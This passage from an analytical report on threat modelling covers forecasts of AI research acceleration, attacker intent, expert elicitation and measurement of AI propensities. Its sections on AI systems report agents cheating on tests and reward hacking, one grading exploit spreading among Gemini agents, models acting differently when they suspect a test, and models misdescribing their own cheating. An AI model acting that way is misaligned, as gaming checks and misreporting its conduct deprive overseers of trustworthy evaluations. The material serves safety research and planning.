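Kokotajlo's starting value is uncertain. He treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The same method gives 44 months from a start of 1.04 and 13 months from a start of 4, so this wide range moves the date by only about two and a half years. Raising the doubling time from five months to ten adds 21 months by itself. It therefore seems more useful to repeat one measurement the same way every few months than to argue about today's exact level. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, their answers can still show roughly how fast the uplift is growing.

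The group also tried a third method, based on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo takes this agreement as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods and say their existing views may have influenced those choices.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Forecasters also work from different evidence, and some of the most important evidence is secret. From August to October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal surveys, test scores for unreleased models, and figures on computing power and staffing.

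Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

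Public estimates of how much AI progress has accelerated are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4.

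The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic let METR publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, and adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement. An acceleration factor of around 2 looks like the best single estimate, but the published evidence alone would also support 1.4.

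Even the lower figure would imply a large change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve partly because companies use more training compute and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose that each normally contributes half of the progress. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

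0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range at this step is four to nine, which she raises to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. With Ord's 1.4, the first two steps still give a little over three. Cotra argues that if such gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

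Direct measurements of this speed-up vary widely:

- Anthropic employees who used its best internal model put their own gain at about 12 times in informal polls. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.
- Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is of the same quality, Kwa's models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.
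- METR's own experiments with software developers gave much lower numbers. An early one found that AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, and a later one found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR (2026) thinks the later result is too low, because developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. One of them compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

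A controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI would do most to close this gap. METR considers this hard to organise but extremely informative, according to The Decoder. Letting more outsiders see Anthropic's redacted evidence, even in confidence, would also help. Several forecasters have already changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said he had been seriously wrong. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year. The expert panel answered its questions six months before METR published, so its dates do not reflect the study.

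### From benchmarks to real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts built on benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 about tasks their own staff gave to AI, and estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate is higher than the company's own because Naam allows for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's estimates.

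Part of this gap comes from who is timed. METR times people with general programming skill, but an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. A ten-hour job on the benchmark might therefore count as one hour inside the company. Removing the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which messy instructions, large codebases and unclear goals could plausibly explain.

Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could do at OpenAI rose much more slowly than the benchmark forecasts implied. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, which is 20 months at four months each, and a planner could add 20 months to each forecast date. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow too, and the panel's later dates will start to look more reasonable. But five months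 of data from one company is weak evidence, especially since OpenAI changed its method during that period.

Naam's figures and METR's can both be right, because an 80% time horizon describes what AI does reliably on its own, while METR's study measured the progress of people and AI working together. One Anthropic researcher told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If nine of the ten attempts fail, the success rate is 10%, but the one that works may still save the researcher a week.

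The same distinction applies to attackers. A criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails loses little when most of them fail, but an intruder whose AI agent sets off an alarm inside a hospital's network may lose access. The benchmark dates are a better guide to the first step, and Naam's evidence is a better guide to the second. Companies could test how well one predicts the other by running the same models on METR's tasks and on a fixed sample of real work, having people with the same expertise time both, and publishing the results every few months.

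### How earlier forecasts have fared

The expert panel also forecast the best 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos. That was already about five-sixths of the way to the level the experts expected by the end of the year, measured from where they started. Anthropic had announced the preview on 7 April, before the survey began, so the experts were partly forecasting something that had already happened. Oddly, they expected time horizons to more than double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take about four years to go from 3.4 hours to eight.

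Expert forecasts have sometimes underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a test of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so luck could have affected the score. But the first accuracy results from the institute's 2022 existential risk tournament also showed that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, which covered competition mathematics, exam questions and questions about long texts.

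A different group made better forecasts. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half of the 421 expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
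| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but off by a factor of two or more on revenue and public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. An event with a 30% chance is not very surprising, but many gave as a reason their doubt that AI models would give real help to people without expert training. For threat modelling, this doubt is a more serious mistake than a wrong benchmark score.

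The AI Futures Project has erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, which it published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In its latest review, the project judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as the scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The project is assessing its own forecast, and the percentage depends on which measures it includes. On at least one measure, events may be ahead of the scenario, which had AI doubling the pace of research only in early 2027.

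In Epoch's review, forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so their records don't settle whose dates to adopt. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what high scores mean for real work. Cotra came third of the 421, which is a good reason to take her seriously about next year and a weaker one for the next decade. The record is evidence against assuming that benchmark progress is about to stall. It is much weaker evidence about real-world effects, which these forecasters both overestimated and underestimated.

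### Planning against dated paths

Most scenarios become more dangerous as soon as AI can do the step that is now the bottleneck, which may be long before it can do every desk job. Planners therefore rarely need a date for AGI. A short list of scenarios, with a forecast of what AI will be able to do at each bottleneck and by when, is more useful.

Suppose the chance of spreading through a hospital's network rises to 0.5 once AI can complete a full day of messy, real work without help 80% of the time. The forecasts in this section support at least three paths. The annual doubling in the last path is an assumption, chosen to represent a widening gap.

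| Path | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Skill carries over | Real work matches the benchmark extrapolation of about nine hours | Already, in late 2026 |
| Skill carries over late | Real tasks start at 16 minutes and double every four months | Mid-2028 |
| The gap widens | Real tasks start at 16 minutes and double once a year | Autumn 2031 |

Expected damage reaches $70 million a year on every path, but the first and last dates are almost five years apart. Their average, the start of 2029, is more than two years too late for the first path and more than two years too early for the last. If the hospital needs a year to divide its network so that intruders can't spread, starting now would leave it ready for the second and third paths. For the first, it would also need something that works within weeks, such as backups disconnected from the network.

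## Judging intent in people and in AI systems

Even if AI soon lets a criminal group spread through a hospital's network, the group may have no interest in hospitals. Intent is usually the factor with the weakest evidence in a threat model. Researchers can check a capability forecast when the next model comes out, but they have no comparable test of what people intend. Analysts infer people's intent from indirect signs, and an AI system's intent from tests that the system may recognise as tests.

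### Signs of willingness

Willingness is the chance that an actor would attack within a stated period *if it were able to*. Analysts usually start estimating it from past attacks. Halstead and Righetti used a dataset of 17 major computer worms, programs that spread themselves from machine to machine. About a quarter of the attackers clearly wanted money, and another quarter may have wanted to cause destruction as widely as possible. About one in eight seem to have been showing off. The motive for 30% of the attacks is unknown.

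The damage from an attack can also be a poor guide to what the attacker intended. Halstead and Righetti separate what attackers wanted from the side effects they foresaw and the ones they didn't foresee. Russia aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine in 2017, but the worm spread to companies in many countries, including Russia. An analyst who assumed Russia intended all that damage would overestimate how much destruction it wanted to cause worldwide.

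Stated aims help a little in judging intent. BlackMatter, a ransomware group, said it would not attack certain sectors. Criminals can lie or change their minds, so a promise like this is more convincing when it serves their interests. BlackMatter's promise did, because attacks that cause a public outcry bring more police attention.

Incentives and deterrence often explain why capable groups hold back from major attacks. The criminals behind the Conficker worm infected about 10 million systems in 2008 but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide group after their attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. North Korea has less to fear from diplomatic pressure and needs money because of sanctions. But its WannaCry worm collected only about $250,000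 in 2017, while a targeted theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million, so it has a financial reason to prefer targeted theft.

The number of possible attackers matters as much as their motives. If each of *N* actors is independently willing to attack with probability *q*, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. The same rule applies to independent routes into a network.

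Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests that there are about a million hobbyist hackers. If only one in 100,000 would release a destructive worm, that is still about ten people, and the chance that at least one would do it is over 99.9%. With 50 skilled gangs, each a thousand times as likely to do so as a hobbyist, the chance is only about 40%. Halstead and Righetti are confident that at least one hobbyist would attack if able, because there are so many hobbyists. They have low confidence in their estimates for gangs and states, because there have been few attacks and the arguments about motives are somewhat speculative. They now think their model should have had a separate factor for the number of actors.

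### Lack of ability or lack of will

Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004, and only two after 2008. Halstead and Righetti think that low-skilled attackers lost the ability to make them, though hackers may have lost interest instead. Microsoft began regular security updates in 2003. The next year it changed the default settings of Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. By one estimate, the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 took two weeks of work for one person. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work at the skill level of a state.

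That explanation is persuasive, but hackers may also have become less willing to release worms. Targeted ransomware was a more profitable use of their skills, and prosecutions gave them a reason to be careful.

The distinction makes little difference to the risk until capability changes. The table gives two fictional accounts of the same group, which has made no successful attack in ten years.

| | Willing but unable | Able but unwilling |
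|---|---|---|
| Chance that it tries in a year | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Chance of ten years without one | 95% | 95% |
| Yearly chance of a successful attack if AI raises success to 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.008 |

Both accounts fit the ten quiet years equally well. But once AI supplies the ability, the risk is 50 times as high on one account as on the other. An analyst who projected the old attack rate forward would be badly wrong if the group had been willing all along.

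Failed attempts can help distinguish groups that lack ability from groups that lack will. A willing but incompetent group would make about five attempts in ten years, while an able but unwilling one would probably make none. Foiled plots, arrests and abandoned purchases of equipment are therefore better evidence of will than successful attacks are. This evidence is incomplete, because people who know that an attack would fail may never try.

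Attackers sometimes gain a new ability suddenly, and analysts can see who uses it. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within eleven weeks, North Korea and Russia had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya. So at least two states had been willing to release a damaging worm, even though the preceding years were quiet. But anyone could download the tools, and the dataset contains no major worm from a hobbyist or gang that used them. Perhaps the rest of the work was still too hard for these attackers, or perhaps fewer of them were willing than their numbers suggest. An AI system that did the rest of the work would remove the difficulty but not any unwillingness to attack.

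AI could change people's willingness to attack as well as their capability. An attack that takes an afternoon may tempt someone who would never spend a year on one, and someone who can work alone has no accomplices to inform on them. Threat modellers therefore need to revise their estimates of both.

### Propensity in AI systems

An AI system's propensity is how often it does something in a given kind of situation when it has the opportunity. An analyst can measure this without deciding whether the model wants anything. xAI (2026), for example, measures deception by its Grok 4.20 model as the rate at which the model lies. The definition specifies the situation because a model's rate of misbehaviour can vary greatly from one task to another, just as a driver who speeds on an empty motorway may never speed outside a school.

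Propensities come largely from training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which makes the behaviour that produced them more likely. If the reward depends on passing a check, the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common. If the method works, developers could trace an unwanted propensity to its cause, which analysts can seldom do with a human attacker's motives.

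In early December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker covering 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

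According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at a rate of 0.8% per opportunity, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 independent opportunities is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is over 98%.

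An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how much a model's cheating varies between them. A model that cheats 0.8% of the time in every scenario has the same score as one that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. The second model is far worse for a company whose work resembles that one scenario, so results for each scenario would be more useful to a planner than the overall ranking.

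Measured cheating rates vary between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure of 4.1%. That is still the best result on CheatBench, where the runner-up, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, has a rate of 39%, but Gray Swan ranks four OpenAI models above Opus 5.5. Grok and Gemini models cheat often on both tests. An analyst can reasonably use the tests to separate frequent cheats from occasional ones, but should not put 4.1% into a threat model as if it were a fixed property of Opus 5.5.

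The British government's AI institute, AISI, tested five models on hacking exercises with clear rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. AISI notes that "cheating" here need not involve an intent to deceive. It found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how developers train the model. This is a good reason to measure propensity again for each new model, since a higher capability score doesn't show whether propensity has risen or fallen.

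These tests mostly measure small-scale dishonesty. Gray Swan says that cheating when little is at stake points to larger problems when the stakes are higher. That is plausible if both come from the same habit of chasing reward. But a cheating rate does not estimate how often a model would sabotage its developer or help an attacker, so those behaviours need their own scenarios and tests.

### Differences between tests and real use

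A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they might be in a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports rates of 57% to 83.7% on one test, depending on the model, but 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 80% of test runs, its measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real jobs, its rate there is 9.1%, more than three times as high. Tests can also overstate cheating, since a model might treat an obvious test as a puzzle in which any trick is allowed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini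 models, and finds mixed evidence on whether this affects the results.

A model's account of itself, like a criminal group's stated aims, needs to be checked against what it did. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of the cases where they had cheated.

The reasoning a model writes out before it acts is another source of evidence, but developers can make it unreliable by training against it. If they penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it might learn to take the same shortcuts without mentioning them. Anyone who judged its propensity from the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model had improved. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that its models' reasoning stays useful for spotting misalignment. Training against any other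 measure of propensity can make that measure unreliable in the same way.

### How many tests are enough

The worst behaviours may also be too rare for a test to find. If a model does something with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

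Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who wants to show that a model would sabotage its work less than once in a million jobs needs three million trials without sabotage. At $10 a trial, testing for one behaviour in one kind of situation would cost $30 million.

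The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure and that the model behaves in tests as it would in use. If testers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the model also recognises 80% of the trials as tests and never misbehaves in those, only a fifth of the trials are informative, and the bound becomes 30/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate in situations the model doesn't recognise as tests is then 1%, ten times the figure in the table.

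Trials are not always independent, either. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 Gemini agents and told them not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. If the first agent had missed the flaw, the others might all have stayed honest, and a tester who counted them as 100 independent trials would have put the upper bound on the cheating rate at 3%. It would be safer to count the whole group as one trial and run the experiment many times.

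The same reasoning applies to quiet years in human history. Halstead and Righetti assume that North Korea was able to launch major worms from 1998 to 2009, note that it launched none, and derive an upper bound of 8% a year. But at 8% a year, 12 quiet years would happen more than a third of the time. The 95% bound is about 22%. (With so few trials the exact formula is better than 3/n, which gives 25%.)

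### Estimating, bounding or assuming intent

A planner can put a single estimate of intent into the threat model, use a range, or assume that anyone able to cause the harm will try. The choice can determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost. For example, suppose a new AI model gives some group an even chance of success in an attack that would cost $10 billion. A safeguard would stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but would cost $400 million a year, mostly in lost work for legitimate users. The expected loss it prevents each year is $4.5 billion (0.9 × 0.5 × $10 billion) times the chance that the group tries that year.

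| Approach | Chance that the group tries | Losses prevented per year | Worth $400 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.04 | $180 million | No |
| Bound | 0.01 to 0.20 | $45 million to $900 million | Depends on the true value |
| Assume | 1 | $4.5 billion | Yes |

Estimating the probability of an attack makes the best use of the available evidence and lets the planner compare safeguards. It works well for ordinary crime, where attacks are frequent enough to count. For a group that has never attacked, a precise-looking figure such as 0.04 may be little more than a guess.

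Giving a range is more honest than giving a single number, but it may not settle the decision. That depends on whether the group's chance of trying is above about 9% a year, the point at which the safeguard becomes worth its cost. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree on whether it is above 9%. If they can't, the planner knows what further evidence is worth paying for, and can look for a cheaper safeguard in the meantime.

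Planning on capability alone is attractive because capability is usually easier to measure than intent, and intentions can change faster than defences. A hospital that needs a year to divide its network can't wait for evidence that a gang plans to attack it. When a model has millions of users, somebody will almost certainly misuse it. For AI systems, the rule of three also implies that it is nearly impossible to show by testing alone that a catastrophic behaviour is rare enough to ignore. The capability thresholds in frontier safety policies largely follow this approach, since they require safeguards once a model *could* contribute to serious harm.

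Assuming that every actor is certain to attack can waste money. If the group's real chance of trying is 0.04, the safeguard costs $220 million a year more than it saves. The assumption is also a poor way to set priorities, since American planners who considered only capability would have to prepare for a British nuclear attack. A plan based on it stays the same when intent falls, so prosecutions and sanctions have no value in it, and a developer that halves its model's rate of cheating has to keep the same safeguards.

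Assuming the worst means taking a side in the disagreement about intent. The American and British analysts who agreed about Soviet capabilities in the early Cold War could have agreed on a plan based on capability alone, but only by adopting the more pessimistic view of Soviet intentions. That may be a sensible choice, but the people who pay for the plan should know that it depends on that view.

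Assuming intent seems reasonable when there are many possible attackers, or when the harm would be irreversible and the safeguard takes fairly few resources. It seems wasteful against a handful of well-studied actors, or for common misbehaviour that developers can measure. Analysts can use different approaches for different scenarios in the same threat model, as long as they record which one they used for each.

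### Fixing the adversary in advance

Nuclear regulators use a limited version of the assumption, called a design basis threat. An authority describes the adversary that a nuclear site must be able to defeat, and the operator designs its defences to match. The American version for sabotage includes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and die. They may work in several teams, carry automatic weapons, use vehicle bombs and have help from an insider. The more detailed description is secret. Mock attackers regularly test whether the guards could stop such a group, but operators don't have to decide whether one exists or wants to attack them.

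The method assumes intent but limits the capability that defenders must plan for. American rules don't require a power plant to defend itself against an enemy state, which is the government's job. The limit contains costs and gives operators a standard that inspectors can check. It also makes the choice of limit very important. In 2006 congressional auditors criticised how the American regulator had revised its threat description after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The regulator had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected, which made it appear to be considering what plants could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do.

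AI developers have a partial equivalent for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A 2024 RAND report on securing weights describes five levels of attack, defined by the resources behind each operation.

| Level | Type of attack | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One non-expert, several days, up to $1,000 |
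| 2 | Professional but opportunistic | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

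Five security levels match the five levels of attack. A developer at security level 3 can probably stop attacks up to level 3, but not attacks by a determined state. RAND thought that AI companies could not reach level 5 in 2024 and would need help from governments to do so.

These levels describe operations, and a powerful actor doesn't use its full resources in every operation. As Halstead and Righetti point out, states carried out both of the 2017 worm attacks, but neither attack needed the resources of RAND's top two levels. A developer that chooses security level 3 is therefore betting that no leading state wants its weights enough to mount a serious operation. RAND's scale makes that bet explicit, but the developer still has to judge how likely it is to be right. Under a design basis threat, a public authority would make that judgement for every developer.

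The same authority could specify an AI system as an adversary. Like the insider in the nuclear version, the system would have legitimate access, in this case to the company's computers. Developers would then assume hostile intent and estimate the system's capabilities from its latest test results, plus a margin for what the tests missed. The description would need updating with every major model, far more often than regulators revise the one for power plants.

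## Collecting estimates from experts

At this stage a threat model is a set of scenarios with blanks. For the hospital, the blanks include the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, and the chance that an intruder with a new AI model spreads through the network. No dataset contains that last probability, so the analyst has to ask people who understand networks and AI. For critical decisions where data are absent or uninformative, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, recommend elicitation, a set procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and the reasons for them. An analyst who just emails three colleagues for their estimates probably won't know whether they all answered the same question.

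### Asking a question with one meaning

*Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* recommends asking a diverse group rather than a single expert, because the group's members can share information and question each other's reasoning. For AI-assisted attacks, the group needs people who know how break-ins work and people who know what AI models can do, since few people know both.

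The next task is to define the quantity. A good test is whether someone who could see the future could answer the question without asking for clarification. "How much will AI help hackers spread through hospital networks?" fails this test. A usable version might be: "Of every 100 times a moderately skilled criminal group gets into a hospital's network over the next 12 months, how many times would the group reach the backup server if it had unrestricted use of an AI model that can do this sample task but nothing harder?"

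The longer question specifies the AI's capability, so experts who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still compare their answers. The analyst can also reuse the answers once a model reaches that level. Murray and colleagues therefore tie their questions to key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how large a risk has become, such as test scores.

Experts should also give a range for each estimate and explain their reasons. The range shows how sure they are, and the reasons can reveal that two experts who gave the same estimate were picturing different hospitals.

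Even professional survey designers can get the wording wrong. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also produced the AGI dates discussed earlier, read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as the average expert's probability of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of panellists.

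An expert's forecast of how a panel will vote is different from the probability she gives the outcome itself. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose the description "rapid progress" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't, so she forecasts a vote share of 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. Another expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and nobody to choose it otherwise. He also forecasts 22.5%, though he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does.

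After readers pointed out the error, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives the result as a forecast of the panel's vote. The correction can't show what question respondents thought they were answering, and at least one panellist said he had misread the question. The institute had a sensible reason for its wording, since it can count votes in 2030 but can't objectively measure whether progress was "rapid". It could have kept the question about the expected vote and also asked for each expert's own probability.

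The format of an answer can matter even more. In an earlier survey from the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Anyone asking about rare events should test both formats on a few people first.

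### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a typical study. The experts read a briefing on the problem and the evidence, and each submits estimates and written reasons without seeing anyone else's. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the reasons behind unusually high or low answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the estimates converge or the experts complete an agreed number of rounds.

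Three rounds usually take three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A risk study of five American nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. The method can also produce false agreement, because people may move towards the group just to finish.

The IDEA protocol is a newer version of Delphi that allows open discussion but keeps the estimates private. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018) presents it as a combination of the most valuable steps from older methods. It works as follows:

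1. The analyst recruits a diverse group and clarifies the questions with them.
2. Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the first two.
3. The analyst shows the group everyone's ranges without names.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
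5. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
6. The analyst combines the second set mathematically.

Asking for the lowest and highest values first discourages experts from settling on one number and drawing a narrow range around it. Step 3 leaves out names because people may otherwise defer to seniority or reputation, as *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* explains. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* adds that the format can get numbers from experts who might otherwise refuse to give any.

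Because experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst has to convert their ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10%, with a range of 5% to 25% and 60% confidence. The analyst can turn this into a 90% range by stretching each side by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from 5 points below the best guess to 7.5, and the upper end from 15 points above it to 22.5, which gives a range of 2.5% to 32.5%. This is a rough rule, and the analyst has to cut off any part of a range that falls below 0% or above 100%.

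The purpose of the discussion is to find out why the estimates differ. Suppose four experts put the chance of intruders spreading through the hospital's network near 0.1 and a fifth says 0.6. If the fifth expert assumed that the intruders already had an administrator's password, the analyst should rewrite the question, and her estimate may then drop to 0.15. But if she knows of recent break-ins that the others haven't heard about, the others should reconsider. In either case, a facilitator who pressed for agreement could get five similar numbers without learning why the original estimates differed.

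The *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* therefore sought agreement on what terms meant but not on the scores. It also cites evidence that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate.

### Scoring experts on known answers

Neither procedure tests whether the experts are good at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed such a test in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). The analyst mixes in "seed" questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, the experts give a median and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Over many questions, 5% of the true answers should fall below an expert's range, 5% above it, and 45% within it on each side of the median.

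Cooke measures how far an expert's results depart from these shares:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

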